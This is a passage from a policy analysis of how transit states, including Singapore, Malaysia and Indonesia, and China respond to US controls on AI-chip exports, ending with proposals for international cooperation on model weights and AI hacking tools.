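Singapore has brought the most important prosecutions, and none of the main charges is for breaking an export control. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that three officers of the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers bought between November 2023 and February 2025. A fourth person allegedly deceived Super Micro about purchases by another firm. The fraud charges carry up to twenty years in prison. Police have also blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million, which they say one defendant bought partly with the proceeds.

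Lawyers for one of the men, Alan Wei, and for the three Aperia companies said their clients would contest all the charges, according to Singapore Law Watch. They asked for the "regulatory flux" in the business to be taken into account.

Singapore's fraud law supports the American control indirectly. Suppliers ask who will use a server largely because American law makes them responsible for the answer. A buyer who lies to them can be committing a crime in Singapore, so Singapore can act without adopting the American rule. But prosecutors must prove that somebody lied, which usually requires evidence about where the servers went.

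Singapore could not get the evidence it needed on Megaspeed, a cloud company under American investigation. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the local market, so police needed records from other countries. Police had begun investigating in February 2025 and learned of the American interest only when American officials came to inspect Megaspeed that June. The ministry says that Super Micro offered little cooperation, and that Singapore asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help several times from September 2025 but received little information. None of the six other people under investigation has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

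If that account is right, the United States asked for enforcement while withholding some of the evidence needed for it. American investigators may have had good reasons, such as protecting their own criminal case. Cooperation with Malaysia also seems to have been limited. Singapore says it sought information from destination countries. However, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Both statements could be true if police had asked informally.

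Ministers from Singapore and the United States met in Washington on 12 and 13 November and agreed to keep talking, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, then said that Singapore does not enforce America's controls but is working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

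In Krasner's terms, Singapore faces an odd choice. Enforcing the American rule with Singaporean officers would keep foreign officials out, but Singapore's law would then follow decisions made in Washington. Inviting American officials to work in Singapore would give up some Westphalian sovereignty in one narrow area but leave Singapore's own law unchanged. Either arrangement would need the government's consent, whereas Washington could require a location check on chips without asking.

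### Malaysia checks chips on the way out

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export or re-export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that importing them still requires no permit, and that the trade ministry insists it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls. The Associated Press attributes the permit rule to American pressure.

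The rule has produced seizures. On 15 October 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 AI servers declared as electric components, worth about $12.2 million, after seizing 72 in June. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) quotes an official who linked both seizures to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts. If each of the 102 servers held eight chips, customs stopped 816 chips, or about two days of smuggling into China at the median estimate for 2024. Inspections can find smuggled servers, but these seizures are a small part of any plausible total.

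Malaysia's rules do little about remote use. Data centres need not disclose their end users, although people in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia is stricter than the government and limits its cloud partners to 49 per cent Chinese business. Officials also cannot use permits for chips leaving the country to detect missing chips unless they know how many arrived. Requiring importers to register chips would fill that gap with little extra work, because they already file customs declarations.

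The Malaysian government's tone changed quickly in November. On the 10th, the trade minister said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation. Three days later, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether the chips had left the country. On the 18th, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that the government had taken a firmer position on the American rule. The next day, a deputy minister promised parliament a review of chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

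Money explains much of this. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of Malaysia's approved investment in the first half of 2026. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled, and one said that no one would lend to a company under American investigation. Malaysia wants American chips and Chinese tenants, and it may lose some of those tenants through enforcement. In *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, Wen (2026) lists willingness to deal with both Washington and Beijing among the region's attractions.

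### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Earlier in 2026, officials in Indonesia had already raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary there as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that they found server racks with no processors. The raid produced evidence that export paperwork could not, but by then the chips were gone. After the November rule, Indonesia said it was reviewing its effects and consulting industry. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the government was "prepared", did not want to be a transit hub and would look more closely at data centres.

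Brazil is far from the Asian routes described in the American prosecutions. Its place on the list may have more to do with Chinese tenants, since ByteDance's TikTok announced in December 2025 a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Brazil has less reason than Singapore to accept American officers, because it has no reputation as a chip trading hub to protect.

All this supports the prediction that the United States would press transit states to enforce its controls. Those states have mostly responded by enforcing their own laws more strictly, but have refused to say that they enforce American law. It is unclear whether this has reduced diversion. When the best-known routes become risky, smugglers may move to countries that neither need a licence nor expect inspections.

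American policy also makes partners less willing to help. Washington wants them to turn away Chinese customers while it licenses H200 sales to China and takes a share of the revenue. ABC News reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A Malaysian minister could reasonably ask why Malaysia should take on a burden that Washington may have postponed for diplomatic reasons.

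### China as the receiving state

Unlike states that receive smuggled drugs, China has little reason to stop smuggled Nvidia chips, since importing them breaks American law but does not, in Beijing's view, harm Chinese security. According to the *Financial Times*, Chinese customs officers had generally let restricted chips in as long as importers paid the duty.

That changed for a time in 2025. After the internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in July, officials pressed companies to avoid the H20. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In October, it reported that customs teams at major ports were closely checking chip shipments, first for the two permitted chips and then for all advanced chips, including smuggled ones. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded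 data centres could no longer use foreign AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any they had installed.

The policy was less strict in 2026. Reuters reported in January that customs officials had said the newly available H200 could not enter China. Two weeks later, it reported that Beijing had conditionally approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for a few large internet companies.

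Beijing had several reasons for discouraging purchases besides its fear of backdoors. Domestic makers such as Huawei improve faster if Chinese programmers write software for their chips. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that America wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology, and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting. Restricting purchases may also have strengthened Beijing's position in trade talks.

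But Chinese developers need more chips than domestic factories can make. The most likely explanation for Beijing's policy changes is that it allows foreign chips when its leading companies would otherwise fall behind, and restricts them when domestic makers can meet demand. If so, it will be strictest about weaker chips that compete with Huawei's, such as the H20, and most relaxed about the powerful chips that Washington most wants to keep out of China. The October 2025 checks on smuggled chips are the exception, and American officials should not expect them to last.

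Those checks also make the evidence harder to interpret, because a rise in smugglers' prices or a fall in the number of chips they move may be due to officers in Shenzhen rather than inspectors in Johor. China was exercising its own interdependence sovereignty, and for a few months its aim overlapped with Washington's.

Beijing can also discourage others from cooperating. In May 2025, after the United States warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A Malaysian operator that refuses a Chinese tenant because of section 744.24 could face a similar complaint. Operators with business in both the United States and China may prefer to cite commercial reasons for such refusals, which would make compliance harder to measure.

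### What cooperation can add

For chips, each country that helps reduces total smuggling a little. If five countries each carry a fifth of the smuggled traffic and one begins stopping half of what passes through it, the total falls by 10 per cent, or by less if smugglers reroute. Shared records could do more than extra inspectors. Nvidia and the server makers know serial numbers and first buyers, Malaysia's customs service knows what landed, and Singapore's police have interviewed the middlemen. A crate declared as electric components is easier to catch if an officer in Kuala Lumpur already knows which serial numbers should be in Singapore.

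A thief can send stolen model weights straight from California to a server in the thief's own country, so officials in a transit country such as Malaysia get no chance to stop the transfer. Other states can still help by arresting and extraditing thieves who travel, warning companies about attackers they have detected, and imposing security duties on data centres where American developers keep copies of the weights.

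Cooperation to restrict the publication of model weights depends on every state that has a capable developer, including the least willing. If four of five such states banned the release of a dangerous model and the fifth let its companies publish an equally capable one, users everywhere could download it. A club of allies like CoCom would therefore achieve little without China, whose companies publish the strongest open models.

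China might join an agreement to keep AI hacking tools from criminals. It has no interest in helping them attack Chinese banks, and its draft catalogue would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code. If both governments agreed to hold back open models above a tested level of hacking ability, each would accept a limit on its own companies in return for protection from the other's releases. That would be a contract in Krasner's sense, and unlike the chip licences it would give each state some control over a flow it fears. Breaches would be easy to see because the models would be public, but by then the files would already have spread. The agreement would therefore have to require testing before release, and the governments would have to trust each other's tests or let foreign inspectors watch their own.
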